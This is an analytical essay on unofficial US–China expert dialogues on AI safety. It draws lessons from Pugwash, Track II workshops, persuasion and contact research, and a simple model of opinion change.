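Western organisers of Pugwash tried to invite scientists from the left and the right, largely to protect the conferences' reputation. The physicist Eric Burhop, who had helped to start the project, stepped back because he feared his left-wing views would damage its reputation.

A range of views may also make persuasion more likely, since the sceptics in the 2023 debate gave most weight to other sceptics' changes of mind. If a Chinese delegation includes one respected doubter who comes home worried, colleagues are more likely to take notice than if every delegate was worried already. Even if the doubter stays unconvinced, the Americans will have heard the objections that other Chinese experts find persuasive.

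A mixed delegation is hard to get from a government that expects its delegates to agree. Ten years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the one at which a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official argued openly about missile defence. Organisers might do better to invite individuals than to ask an institution to send a team, though the institution may still decide who can travel.

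### China's withdrawal and the use of third countries

A government that chooses the delegates can also stop them from attending. China's main participant in Pugwash was the physicist Zhou Peiyuan, who attended the 1958 and 1959 conferences alone and led the delegation to the delayed Moscow meeting in late 1960. Barrett (2020) recounts in *Minding the Gap* that officials selected, prepared and debriefed him.

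Officials in Beijing had turned against Pugwash months before the Moscow conference. They thought Soviet, American and British interests dominated it, and they sent a delegation mainly to keep up the appearance of friendship with the Soviet Union. After that, China stopped answering invitations and did not return until 1985. Zhou supported the decision to leave, but Barrett suspects he was following the political mood more than his own beliefs.

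The organisers tried to win China back through people from other countries. Dorothy Hodgkin, a British chemist with friends in China, also had connections in Ghana, where China had an influential ambassador. In 1965 Hodgkin and several American scientists planned a small meeting in Ghana that would include Chinese scientists but not use the Pugwash name. The ambassador was noncommittal, and a coup in February 1966 ended the plan. Barrett doubts that Beijing would have agreed anyway, because the Americans wanted to discuss the Vietnam War and China's first nuclear test.

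People from third countries are worth including because they may be able to approach a government when formal invitations have failed. Hodgkin, for example, could approach an ambassador after Pugwash's invitations had failed. But people from third countries cannot make a government want to talk, and they may not seem neutral, since Beijing counted the British among the powers that dominated Pugwash.

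Singapore now plays a role like the one Hodgkin hoped Ghana would play. The head of its AI safety institute signed statements from two of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, and an executive of the government's media regulator signed one. American and Chinese participants may accept an argument more easily from a Singaporean than from a rival, but researchers have not tested this guess.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

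Pugwash could hardly have started without the businessman Cyrus Eaton. He paid for the first two conferences and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 that the Americans raised to travel to the third, in Austria. He also lent the organisers his staff, who processed nearly 1,000 pages of papers and records at the Lac Beauport conference alone. The fourth conference had neither his money nor his staff. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash from London, thought it was less effective than the others, probably because it was badly organised.

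In return, Eaton became the public face of the conferences. He attacked American foreign policy on television and praised Khrushchev, and newspapers tended to treat his opinions as Pugwash's. Rabinowitch complained of press reports that made the scientists look like "Eaton's puppets". In May 1960, just after a summit in Paris collapsed, Khrushchev delayed his flight out of the city to chat with Eaton and his wife on camera for twenty minutes. In July, Eaton accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize in Pugwash itself. That autumn, the three American members of the organising committee announced that they would take no more of his money.

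Zaidi's *The Pugwash scientists' conferences, Cyrus Eaton and the clash of internationalisms, 1954–1961* takes a kinder view of Eaton than most historians and argues that he was genuinely committed to peace. Even if he was, his reputation made Pugwash riskier for the scientists it most needed, Americans with government connections. It is hard to say how many stayed away because of him, since the election and the Soviet government's open enthusiasm for Pugwash also frightened people off.

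Breaking with Eaton made Pugwash more respectable in Washington but less so in Beijing. Chinese officials liked Eaton, who had called for better relations with China. As late as 1962, they cited the Americans' efforts to keep him at a distance as evidence of "reactionary" American influence over the conferences. So a donor whom one government considers neutral may look partisan to the other.

Organisers can reduce the problem by having an established institution in each country support that country's participants. In 1980 the US National Academy of Sciences set up a committee that held private arms control talks with Soviet scientists, and its chairman, Wolfgang Panofsky, later sought a similar dialogue with Chinese scientists, according to *Controlled Exchanges* (2019). An American scientist could more easily explain a trip for the Academy than one at Eaton's expense. But such institutions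 tend to be closer to their governments.

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. This should reassure people who worry about commercial influence, but it would not satisfy someone in Washington or Beijing who wanted to know which country the donors came from.

### Regulars and newcomers

Anyone who had attended one Pugwash conference could call themselves a "Pugwashite", but an invitation one year did not guarantee another. About 430 scientists had attended at least once by 1967. A smaller number came repeatedly and gave the conferences some continuity. Zhou, for example, led China's delegation in 1960 and again when China returned 25 years later.

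The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have a similar mixture. Their website lists 47 people who signed at least one of the first three statements, in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024. Eleven signed all three, including the two founders of the Safe AI Forum, and 27 signed only one. Newcomers made up 13 of the 25 signatories at the second meeting and 14 of the 33 at the third.

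Organisers can see whether participants' views develop if they invite the same people each time. Changing the group lets them reach more people and compare newcomers with regulars. They can do both by inviting a core of regulars and some new guests each time, as long as somebody asks the newcomers what they think before they arrive.

### Did the AI scientists change their minds?

Several of these participants were so well known that their views are on public record. The best known is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who first signed an IDAIS statement in Beijing in March 2024. He had changed his mind ten months before that, his first meeting. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away. When a BBC radio interviewer asked him in December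 2024 whether he had changed his earlier estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, he said "Not really" and gave a range of 10% to 20%.

Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, was also concerned about AI risk before he helped convene the first meeting in October 2023. He had already signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

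The Chinese participants matter more for judging whether a dialogue can spread concern from one country to another. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University, a former president of the technology company Baidu, also helped convene the first meeting. He had signed the same statement on extinction in May 2023, five months earlier. IDAIS therefore did not persuade him, though foreign colleagues may have done so before he signed.

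Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, is a harder case because her record does not show whether dialogue changed her mind. She first signed an IDAIS statement in March 2024, and signed two more in September 2024 and July 2025. These statements warn of AI systems that escape human control. An article she wrote in 2020 with John Allen, then president of Brookings, was mainly about the dangers of AI in weapons. Her concerns may have widened after that, or she may have already worried about loss of control in 2020 and not written about it. She had also taken part in the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua since 2019, so even the 2020 article does not show what she thought before she discussed AI with Americans.

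In three of the four cases, the participant publicly agreed about the basic danger before the first meeting, and in the fourth there is too little evidence to tell. This is a clear selection effect. Participants may still have learned something. Hinton may have come away from Beijing with a different view of what Chinese scientists believe, and Zhang with a different view of which rules would work, but they would not necessarily have said so in public.

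Four famous people are also a poor guide to the other participants. The website names only those who signed, so anyone who attended but refused to sign would not appear. The group is unusual too, since many Chinese experts in other unofficial talks cared more about export controls than about extinction. If IDAIS changed anyone's mind about the risk, it was more likely one of its less famous guests, such as the Chinese company executives who signed in Beijing.

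### Propaganda and intelligence gathering

Critics of unofficial dialogues say authoritarian governments use them to spread propaganda, influence foreign experts and collect intelligence. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018) write in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* that some historians have described scientists who campaigned for arms control as unwitting assets of Soviet foreign policy, or even as a threat to Western democracy.

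The Soviet government used Pugwash in this way. Weeks after the first conference, foreign minister Andrei Gromyko suggested taking advantage of the growing movement of scientists against nuclear tests. The Party ordered a press campaign, and by 13 August 1957 it had collected 198 Soviet scientists' signatures on a statement that praised Pugwash and supported the latest Soviet proposal, which was to halt tests without requiring inspections. Chinese officials likewise wanted their delegates to win over sympathetic foreign scientists, and in 1960 they also hoped to open a private channel to the incoming Kennedy administration (Barrett 2018, *China's "People's Diplomacy" and the Pugwash Conferences*).

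Foreign guests can be useful to a host government without repeating its slogans. Barrett's later book, *China's Cold War Science Diplomacy* (2022), describes British socialist scientists who visited China between the 1950s and the 1970s. The Chinese state valued them because, as scientists, they could speak with authority about what they had seen in China. Critics could make a similar argument about the AI scientists who met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing meeting in 2024.

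Pugwash's organisers answered such charges by insisting on their political neutrality, inviting Western scientists of different political views, and breaking with Eaton. They also described their closed meetings as "private but not secret", since they sent the proceedings to heads of state. These answers did little to satisfy Western critics. A better reply is that when a government sends delegates to persuade foreigners, the delegates also hear the foreigners' arguments. Lüscher concludes that Pugwash was more than another stage for Soviet propaganda, because it let scientists make contacts across the Iron Curtain. Mikhail Millionshchikov came to Pugwash through the same Soviet system of control, yet he seems to have changed his mind about missile defence.

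The concern about intelligence gathering is harder to answer, partly because every side does it. After the Chinese nuclear physicist Yang Fujia visited the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in 1978, he arranged for American scientists and intelligence staff to see nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that what they learned about the depth and geology of the test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese weapons. In return, the Americans shared methods for tracking nuclear material and monitoring arms control agreements. Even so, a Chinese security official could reasonably have regretted the visits.

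AI dialogues carry a similar risk, because a participant who describes how a model failed a safety test may also reveal how to make it fail. Singer suggests that in official talks the two countries discuss how to organise such tests, but not specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or the prompts that extract sensitive information. Organisers of unofficial meetings could use the same rule when choosing guests. They would need people who know a test well enough to explain why its result is alarming, and whose employers have agreed in advance on what they may say.

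## Privacy, informal contact and trust

Mikhail Millionshchikov called the Americans' paper on missile defence crazy at breakfast with his own delegation. Months later, in a cafeteria and with no delegation to speak for, he told Murray Gell-Mann that it was not so crazy. Both conversations were informal, but only the second was at all private.

Privacy depends on who can hear what a participant says, or find out later. Informality depends on how people meet, for example over meals, on walks, or in small groups without prepared statements. A closed session is private but still formal if each delegation reads out a paper, and an informal conference dinner isn't private if journalists are at the table.

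The Chatham House Rule bars participants from telling outsiders who said what, but a speaker's own colleagues still hear it. A Chinese scholar may worry less about being quoted in newspapers than about the colleague who will write the report on the trip. Organisers can give participants privacy from their colleagues by sending them on walks in pairs, one from each country.

### What privacy does to a discussion

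An expert who publicly doubts her government's policy may lose her access to ministers, so she has a reason to keep defending that policy. In private she can admit her doubt and find out whether the other side has an answer. She can also think aloud, and people often notice what is wrong with an idea only when they try to explain it.

Privacy can also make it easier for listeners to judge whether a speaker is sincere. Suppose an American thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese colleague worries about losing control of AI. Suppose also that 30% of worried experts would say so in public, as would 20% of unworried ones, because it sounds responsible. Hearing the colleague say it in public would raise the American's estimate only to 60%, or 30 ÷ (30 + 20). If 80% of worried experts would say it in private, and still only 20% of unworried ones, hearing this in private would raise the estimate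 to 80%. But if 60% of unworried experts would claim in private to be worried, because nobody could hold them to it, the estimate would rise only to 57%.

Some of the best evidence on privacy comes from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets American interest rates. Its members had mostly assumed that no verbatim record of their meetings survived. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) compared how newer and more experienced members spoke before and after the change, expecting publicity to affect newer members most because they still had reputations to make. After the change, newer members came better prepared but also conformed more. A measure of members' influence on what their colleagues said suggested that the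 better preparation outweighed the greater conformity.

Privacy can make experts both franker and lazier. But the committee's members were colleagues from one country, so nobody was going to accuse them of siding with an enemy. Publicity probably does more harm to discussions between experts from rival states.

### Checkel's five conditions

Political scientists have studied when argument, rather than pressure or reward, changes an official's mind. In *Why Comply?*, Checkel (2001) took five conditions from social psychology and looked for them in Ukraine and Germany, where the Council of Europe was promoting more inclusive rules on citizenship and minorities. The table applies the same conditions to AI.

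| Persuasion is more likely when | Ukraine, 1993–94 | A US–China dialogue on AI |
|---|---|---|
| The listener faces something new or uncertain | A new state had to decide who its citizens were | Likeliest just after a surprising model or accident |
| The listener has few firm beliefs against the message | The officials were new to the subject | Rare among specialists, commoner among foreign-policy scholars |
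| The speaker has authority in a group the listener belongs to or wants to join | Council staff advised a country that wanted to join | A famous computer scientist has authority as a scientist but is still a foreigner |
| The speaker argues seriously and does not lecture | Experts and officials talked calmly | Depends on the guests and the chair |
| The setting is private and removed from politics | A commission met out of public view for two years | Outsiders are absent, but each side's colleagues are not |

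Checkel interviewed 85 people who had taken part in the policy debates, some of them twice. He asked those who had been in small meetings whether coercion, bargaining, imitation or persuasion best described what had happened. In Ukraine most chose persuasion. One of them was Petro Chaliy, an academic who had written on constitutional law before he took charge of citizenship policy in the president's office. Chaliy spoke of "changing people's minds", and gave much the same account in his articles and reports. Much of the change came before the summer of 1994, when Ukraine elected a new president and decided to seek closer ties with the West, so that decision cannot explain that earlier change.

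In Germany, the equivalent official had worked on citizenship for many years under a law from 1913. Checkel found that public campaigns and political calculation had more influence there than argument.

Checkel calls the two cases "plausibility probes" and says they cannot separate the five conditions. Ukraine had both inexperienced officials and secluded meetings, while Germany had neither, so privacy may have contributed a great deal or nothing. The interviewees also had a motive to choose persuasion from the list, because being convinced is more flattering than being pressured. Checkel's comparison with Chaliy's published work only partly addresses this, since an official would be unlikely to admit in print that he had given in to pressure.

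Moravcsik, in *Bringing Constructivist Integration Theory Out of the Clouds*, objects that all five conditions would also hold if people were simply calculating their interests. Information is worth more in a new situation, so anyone would work harder to gather it. A speaker from the listener's own group probably shares the listener's goals and has little reason to mislead. On this view, serious argument persuades when the speaker sacrifices something to back a claim. An American company that showed Chinese guests how its own model had failed a safety test might therefore persuade them more than a day of courteous discussion would.

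Organisers can use the conditions whichever explanation is right, but the difference matters after the meeting. Someone convinced by an argument should keep the new belief when incentives change, while someone who has only adjusted to incentives may drop it.

### Chinese diplomats in security institutions

Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard studied people more like the Chinese participants in an AI dialogue. His book *Social States* follows Chinese diplomats through four security institutions and negotiations between 1980 and 2000, and distinguishes three ways that taking part might have changed their behavior. Participants may copy others to cope as newcomers (mimicking), act to win approval or avoid shame (social influence), or come to hold a different view (persuasion). Only persuasion changes beliefs, though a government might sign an agreement because of any of the three.

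Johnston also proposed conditions, which overlap with Checkel's but are mostly about how a meeting is set up. As Johnston (2001) argued in *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments*, persuasion is likeliest when:

- the group is small;
- its members recognise some of their number as authorities;
- it decides by consensus;
- its job is to discuss a problem, with no benefits to divide up;
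- the people in the room have some freedom from their superiors.

An organiser who wants experts to reconsider the evidence on AI risk should keep the meeting small and closed. Social influence works best under nearly opposite conditions, because a large audience can give more praise and blame, and recorded votes show who deserves it. Experts therefore need to be watched if the goal is to get them to take a public position. A dialogue that pursues both goals in the same afternoon may do poorly at both.

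Most AI dialogues meet the first and fourth of Johnston's conditions. The fifth is doubtful for Chinese participants and for some Americans. The second is awkward to meet because a meeting of rivals has to treat the two sides as equals. Organisers can address this by assigning authority by subject instead of by country, so that whoever ran a test, Chinese or American, leads the discussion of it.

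Johnston's main example of persuasion is the ASEAN Regional Forum, a loosely organised security forum that began meeting in 1994. China joined warily, and in March 1997 it hosted one of the forum's meetings on confidence-building measures in Beijing. Johnston argues that Chinese officials who attended came to see such talks as legitimate and useful, and made the case for them at home. He attributes China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 mainly to social influence. The treaty limited China's weapons programme, but staying out would have damaged its reputation.

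The evidence comes largely from anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Olson (2012) reports in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought* that Johnston admits secrecy around Chinese security policy makes such research difficult. Olson also criticizes Johnston's book for ignoring whether the other governments' representatives changed. This is a serious gap when applying the book to AI dialogues, because Americans who expect to do all the persuading may be poor dialogue partners.

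A simpler explanation of China's behaviour is that Beijing concluded it could pursue its interests better from inside the forum than from outside. Goldstein (2003), in *An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy*, attributes this view to the Japanese scholar Masashi Nishihara. An official who reaches that conclusion has learned something about tactics but may think about security exactly as before. Acharya (2011), in *Asian Regional Institutions and the Possibilities for Socializing the Behavior of States*, takes a middle position, arguing that the interests and values of states such as China and Viet Nam did not change permanently but changed enough to produce new kinds of cooperation. However, Acharya was writing about governments, and a government's behaviour can change because different people have won an argument inside it, even if no individual has changed their mind.

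Several people Goldstein interviewed in Beijing in 1998 liked Track II talks because they could explore options there that powerful Chinese officials distrusted, so the privacy that mattered to them was from other parts of their own government.

### Liking people and agreeing with them

Organisers put a lot of faith in dinners and excursions. The theory behind this comes from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who argued in 1954 that contact between groups could reduce prejudice, which he defined as antipathy based on a faulty and inflexible generalisation. Cuhadar and Dayton list four conditions that psychologists came to regard as favourable: equal status, a common goal, cooperation in which each group depends on the other, and the support of laws, customs or institutions.

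*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies. People who had more contact with other groups were less prejudiced, with an average correlation of about −0.21, which means contact accounted for about 4% of the variation in prejudice. The correlation was −0.29 in programmes designed to meet Allport's conditions and −0.20 elsewhere, so the conditions seem to help but not to be essential. Many of the studies did not assign people to contact at random, so the correlation may arise because tolerant people seek more contact.

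In *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (2019), Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green reviewed the 27 studies they found that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, so a typical person who had contact showed less prejudice than about 65% of those who had none. Effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were substantially weaker, and none of the studies measured such prejudice among adults over 25. These results give some reason to expect that a week of shared meals will make participants warmer toward each other, but the people studied were very unlike a retired general from Beijing or a laboratory director from California.

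A Chinese engineer may come to like an American colleague very much and still think she exaggerates the chance that a model will escape its developers' control. The opponents in the 2023 forecasting debate came to understand each other well, but their estimates of the risk barely converged. Friendship may lead a listener to consider an argument more fairly, and it can make a report of a failed test more believable. But it adds nothing if the listener has already weighed the argument and has no reason to doubt the report. It can even hinder the discussion, since people dislike contradicting their friends.

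Warmth towards one person doesn't automatically extend to that person's group. An American participant may decide that her Chinese friend is an exception. Cuhadar and Dayton explain that psychologists disagree about the remedy. Some would play down group membership so that people meet as individuals, while others would keep it visible so that each side sees the other's members as typical of their group. Pettigrew suggested starting with the first approach and moving to the second, because people are anxious at first and need to relax before they talk as members of groups. In an AI dialogue, that could mean leaving nationality out of the conversation at the first dinner and asking on the second day how laboratories in each country would react to a proposal.

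The attitudes of people who were not at the meeting can change too. Cuhadar and Dayton cite research in which people who merely knew of a friendship between members of different groups showed less prejudice than others. A researcher in Shanghai who hears a respected colleague speak well of an American researcher may become a little more willing to read the American's work.

### How a problem-solving workshop runs

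Problem-solving workshops are meant to do more than help people get along. John Burton, a former Australian diplomat, developed the method, which he called "controlled communication", in the mid-1960s while trying to settle a conflict between Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia. Fraser (2012) notes in *Track Two Diplomacy* that scholars still debate how much that first effort affected the outcome.

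Herbert Kelman's version usually brought together three to six people from each side for a long weekend. The facilitators first met each side separately to explain the rules. Participants had to keep the discussion confidential, address each other rather than their supporters at home, and analyse the conflict without arguing over who was to blame.

The participants began by describing the mood in their own societies. Each side then explained the needs and fears that any solution would have to address, while the other asked questions until it understood them. They waited until then to look together for ideas that might satisfy both sides. Finally, they discussed what would stop their leaders from accepting those ideas, and how each side could make it easier for the other to accept them.

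The facilitators, usually social scientists, did not propose settlements. *The Problem-Solving Workshop* describes three ways they intervened. They could offer a theory, for instance that each side tends to see its own weapons as defensive. They could comment on the content of the discussion. They could also comment on its process, as when an exchange in the room repeated a pattern of the wider conflict. In addition, they relied on the university setting, where people who would feel obliged to defend their nation at a negotiating table may instead feel obliged to be analytical.

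An AI workshop could discuss accident reporting. The American participants might fear that a Chinese laboratory would hide a dangerous failure, while the Chinese participants might tell them they fear that Washington would use an honest report to justify more export controls. Once each side could state the other's fear accurately, they could look for a way to report the danger without revealing which laboratory or chips were involved. They would then have to ask whether Congress would punish an American company for sending such a report, and whether a Chinese ministry would allow one.

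The procedure would help less with a disagreement about how likely a model is to deceive its developers, because describing either country's needs and fears would not settle that question.

Unofficial talks between Americans and Iranians illustrate what participants can learn from private discussion. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton study based partly on interviews with 80 organisers and participants of Track II talks, reports that the American-Iranian talks ran for more than ten years before the interim nuclear agreement of November 2013. Several members of Iran's negotiating team, including the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, had taken part and gained a better understanding of American positions. Zarif had also studied in the United States and represented Iran at the United Nations in New York, so he had other opportunities to learn about those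 positions.

### When everyone already agrees

Small, private and friendly groups can also lead their members astray. When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they tend to end up with a more extreme version of their earlier view, which psychologists call group polarisation. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie assembled small groups in two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. After discussing a treaty on global warming and two other contested policies, the Boulder participants had moved to the left and those from Colorado Springs to the right. They gave their final opinions anonymously, so they were not just being polite to the group.

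A group that leans one way can move further that way partly because its members hear more arguments for that side. If five of six people lean one way and each gives two arguments for their own view, everyone hears ten arguments on one side and two on the other. People also like to be good members of a group, and may take a position slightly more extreme than its average to show it.

Despite its mix of nationalities, a meeting between Americans and Chinese has little diversity of opinion on the main question if the organisers have invited only people who are worried about AI. Participants may go home more alarmed without having heard any new evidence, and this would register as a success in a before-and-after survey. A room full of sceptics could become more complacent in the same way. Checkel acknowledges the problem, comparing some of the persuasion he describes to "groupthink".

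The obvious remedy is to invite doubters from both countries. Organisers can also ask everyone to write down an estimate and the best argument against it before the discussion starts, so that the discussion includes minority arguments. In the deliberative polls that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, random samples of citizens read balanced briefing papers and talk in moderated groups. These groups have generally not polarised as the Colorado groups did. An expert dialogue can use moderators and balanced briefing papers too, although it cannot recruit its participants at random.

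### Disowned words and broken confidences

Confidentiality is partly meant to let people retract what they said, but doing so harms anyone who relied on their word. Israelis and Palestinians who met privately in Stockholm in 1995 worked closely with senior figures on both sides and, according to Allen and colleagues, helped to produce an understanding of what a final peace agreement would contain. It did not lead to formal negotiations, and the Palestinian leadership later disavowed the document. The Israeli side could learn little from the private agreement about what Palestinian leaders would defend in public, though this doesn't show that the people who drafted it were insincere.

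A Chinese expert could agree with an American counterpart over dinner that both countries should report AI accidents, and then write an article in Beijing rejecting the idea. The American could not quote what the expert said at dinner without breaking the confidentiality rule, and could not tell whether the expert had agreed out of politeness or written the article out of caution.

Confidentiality can also fail. Allen and colleagues warn that a leak may expose American officials to criticism from Congress and, in the Middle East, endanger participants' families. They think an experienced sponsor is essential for keeping such talks secret. But a participant who has read about leaks will be guarded no matter how experienced the sponsor is.

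Organisers can reduce both problems by having the group agree, before anyone leaves, on a short list of points that participants may repeat without naming who made them. Participants then know what may become public, and find it harder to deny that the group discussed those points. Checkel's interviews also suggest a way to check whether participants were persuaded. Someone who was persuaded should give similar reasons in different settings, so an organiser could privately ask participants some months later what they told their colleagues at home. A participant who made the argument to a sceptical superior probably believes it.

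### When contact confirms suspicion

Cuhadar and Dayton describe an experiment in which the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided boys at a summer camp into competing groups, which soon showed bias against one another. Contact can easily create conflict when groups compete and have no common goals. American and Chinese AI experts meet to discuss a technology in which their countries are competing for the lead.

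Informality is also risky, because relaxed people say things they would never put in a paper. The Americans who heard the remark about "one dead American" could have taken it as a bad joke or as the speaker's real view. A facilitator can ask such a speaker to explain, preferably soon and in a small group. Otherwise, the visitors may remember the remark better than anything else.

Allen and colleagues report that some participants leave Track II talks less confident that the two sides can agree. These participants may have understood the other side correctly for the first time, though an organiser may blame the atmosphere of the meeting. If Chinese experts will not support inspections of their laboratories under any conditions, an American who arrives hopeful and leaves discouraged has changed their mind for a good reason.

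## How long a dialogue lasts and how often it meets

A dialogue can be long in the hours participants spend together, in the number of times they meet, or in how long the same people keep coming back. The 2023 forecasting debate was long only in hours, with the median sceptic spending 80 hours on it within eight weeks. Pugwash has held conferences since 1957, but only a minority of the scientists who attended in its first decade came regularly.

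The total hours of discussion and the number of meetings could matter for different reasons. Extra hours let people get through more arguments. Extra meetings give them time to go home, look for objections and return with them, as Mikhail Millionshchikov may have done between the breakfast in Udaipur and the cafeteria in Dubna. Participants who already know one another also don't have to spend the first morning explaining their positions, and they can remind a colleague of what he said last time. An organiser who has six days for discussion must choose between one six-day meeting and three two-day meetings, and there is little evidence on which would change more minds.

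### Diminishing returns in a simple model

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model of opinion change in 1990 that makes the effect of repeated meetings easier to think about. Each person listens to the others and moves towards the average of the group, but also stays partly attached to the opinion they started with. After each meeting:

new opinion = (1 − anchor) × (weighted average of everyone's current opinions) + anchor × (own first opinion)

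Suppose one expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and another puts it at 50%. Each gives their own opinion a weight of 0.7 and the other's a weight of 0.3, and the anchor to their starting opinion is 0.2. At the first meeting, the less worried expert's weighted average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22%. The anchor then pulls this back to 0.8 × 22 + 0.2 × 10 = 19.6%. The same arithmetic brings the more worried expert down to 40.4%.

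| After meeting | Less worried expert | More worried expert | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 40 |
| 1 | 19.6% | 40.4% | 20.8 |
| 2 | 22.7% | 37.3% | 14.7 |
| 3 | 23.7% | 36.3% | 12.7 |
| Many | 24.1% | 35.9% | 11.8 |

The first meeting closes 19 points of the gap, the second closes six and the third closes two. The gap never falls below about 12 points, however many times the two experts meet. The anchor keeps them apart. Without it, the gap would shrink to 16 points, then to 6, and eventually to nothing.

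More stubborn people would gain even less from meeting again. With an anchor of 0.7, the gap falls to 33 points after one meeting and never gets below 32, a fall of about a fifth. The gap between the median estimates in the 2023 debate fell by roughly the same proportion, although several participants there gave reasons for changing their estimates that had nothing to do with their opponents.

The model illustrates diminishing returns but isn't evidence for them, because its weights are invented. In the model, the two experts also never read the news, learn the result of a test or forget what the other said, and their views can't move further apart.

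### What happens after people go home

Follow-up studies of workshops in Sri Lanka and in Israel and the Palestinian territories had conflicting results. In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, Malhotra and Liyanage (2005) studied people who attended a four-day workshop in Sri Lanka during its ethnic conflict. A year later, participants felt more empathy towards the other ethnic group than two comparison groups did. They also gave more money to help poor children from the other ethnic group, which is harder to fake than a questionnaire answer. If a four-day workshop can have an effect that lasts a year, a dialogue might not need many meetings.

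The Israeli–Palestinian research is less encouraging. Salomon (2013) reports in *Lessons from Research on Peace Education in Israel/Palestine* that short programmes for young people consistently improved their attitudes and their willingness to meet the other side, but the gains soon wore off completely. Salomon blames the media, friends and the political atmosphere at home. Rosen and Perkins (2013) also describe the effects as short-lived in *Shallow Roots Require Constant Watering*.

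A small randomised trial followed people for much longer. Levy, Influs and colleagues (2022), in *Dialogue intervention for youth amidst intractable conflict attenuates neural prejudice response*, assigned Israeli and Palestinian 16- to 18-year-olds to either an eight-week dialogue or a control group, and interviewed them beforehand and again about five months later. Support for peace rose from 1.46 to 1.60 on the researchers' scale in the dialogue group and did not change in the control group. Seven years later, 35 people from the two groups answered a survey about compromise and working for peace. The dialogue group averaged 2.52 and the control group 2.47, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

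Levy and colleagues instead emphasise that participants whose brain responses to the other group had changed most after the dialogue were more in favour of compromise seven years later. But brain responses had not changed significantly more in the dialogue group than in the control group, so this correlation does not show that the dialogue had a lasting effect. With only 35 people, the survey could also have missed a modest effect. Such long follow-ups are very rare. Levy and colleagues cite a review of 418 experiments on reducing prejudice, only 1% of which measured the effect a month later.

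If opinions drift back between meetings, the time between meetings matters. Suppose the two experts in the model lose half their progress before each new meeting. Their gap would settle into a cycle, narrowing to 17 points at each meeting and widening to 29 before the next. If they met more often and lost only a quarter, the gap would move between 15 and 21 points. The tenth meeting would then be worth holding even though it brought the experts no closer than the ninth had, because without it they would drift further apart.

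### Bringing a faded change back

Changes that have faded can return without another meeting. In an experiment Salomon describes, from Rosen and Salomon's *Durability of peace education effects in the shadow of conflict*, people who had been through a peace programme had to present the other side's case to their own peers, who were told to challenge it. An Israeli Jew, for example, would defend the Palestinian account of the conflict in front of other Israeli Jews. Afterwards the faded changes returned, compared with a control group that had not done the exercise. Salomon's explanation is that people feel uncomfortable when they hear themselves defend a view they reject, and reduce the discomfort by agreeing with that view a little. In two other studies, the changes returned when participants told younger students about the programme, or wrote down what they had liked and disliked about it.

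Participants in Track II dialogues may unintentionally do something similar to Rosen and Salomon's role-players, as when an American returns from a meeting and explains the Chinese position to doubtful colleagues at the Pentagon. If the comparison holds, briefing those colleagues may do as much to preserve the American's new understanding as attending the next meeting. But participants who are afraid to present the other side's case fairly at home, as many Soviet delegates to Pugwash probably were, would miss this benefit.

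Rosen and Salomon also found that a programme could change attitudes such as "I can trust the Palestinians", but not convictions such as "We have the historical right to this land", which underlie many of a person's other beliefs about the conflict.

More hours do not guarantee that two groups will move towards each other. Salomon describes a programme that ran in Jewish and Palestinian schools, separately but at the same time, for two hours a week over six to eight months. The Jewish students became more willing to accept the Palestinian account as legitimate, while the Palestinian students became more attached to their own. Salomon thinks the Palestinians, as a minority, used the programme to make themselves heard. American and Chinese experts may also want different things from the same dialogue series, and a longer series would not necessarily bring them together.

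### How far students resemble senior scientists

Most of the Israeli and Palestinian participants in these studies were school or university students. A computer scientist of 60 has read far more about AI than a 17-year-old has about most political questions, and has often defended an opinion in print. In the model, that would mean a larger anchor and a smaller effect from each meeting. A change in the scientist's opinion may also last longer, because specialists are reminded of what they learn when they use it at work.

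The studies also measured different things. Empathy, trust and support for peace depend heavily on mood and the day's news, so it is not surprising that they fade when fighting resumes. But an American who has learned what Chinese colleagues mean by "loss of control" has no reason to forget it when new export controls are imposed. The fading of warmth among students is therefore reasonable evidence that trust between experts could fade too, but much weaker evidence about experts' beliefs about the other side, and weaker still about their estimates of risk.

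### The Dartmouth Conference

The Dartmouth Conference, a Cold War series of meetings solely between Soviet and American citizens, began in 1960, when the American magazine editor Norman Cousins brought a prominent group from both countries to Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Early participants included writers and scholars as well as people with experience of government. The third meeting, in Massachusetts in October 1962, coincided with the Cuban missile crisis, and the participants decided to carry on. The series then paused between 1964 and 1969, as the war in Vietnam escalated.

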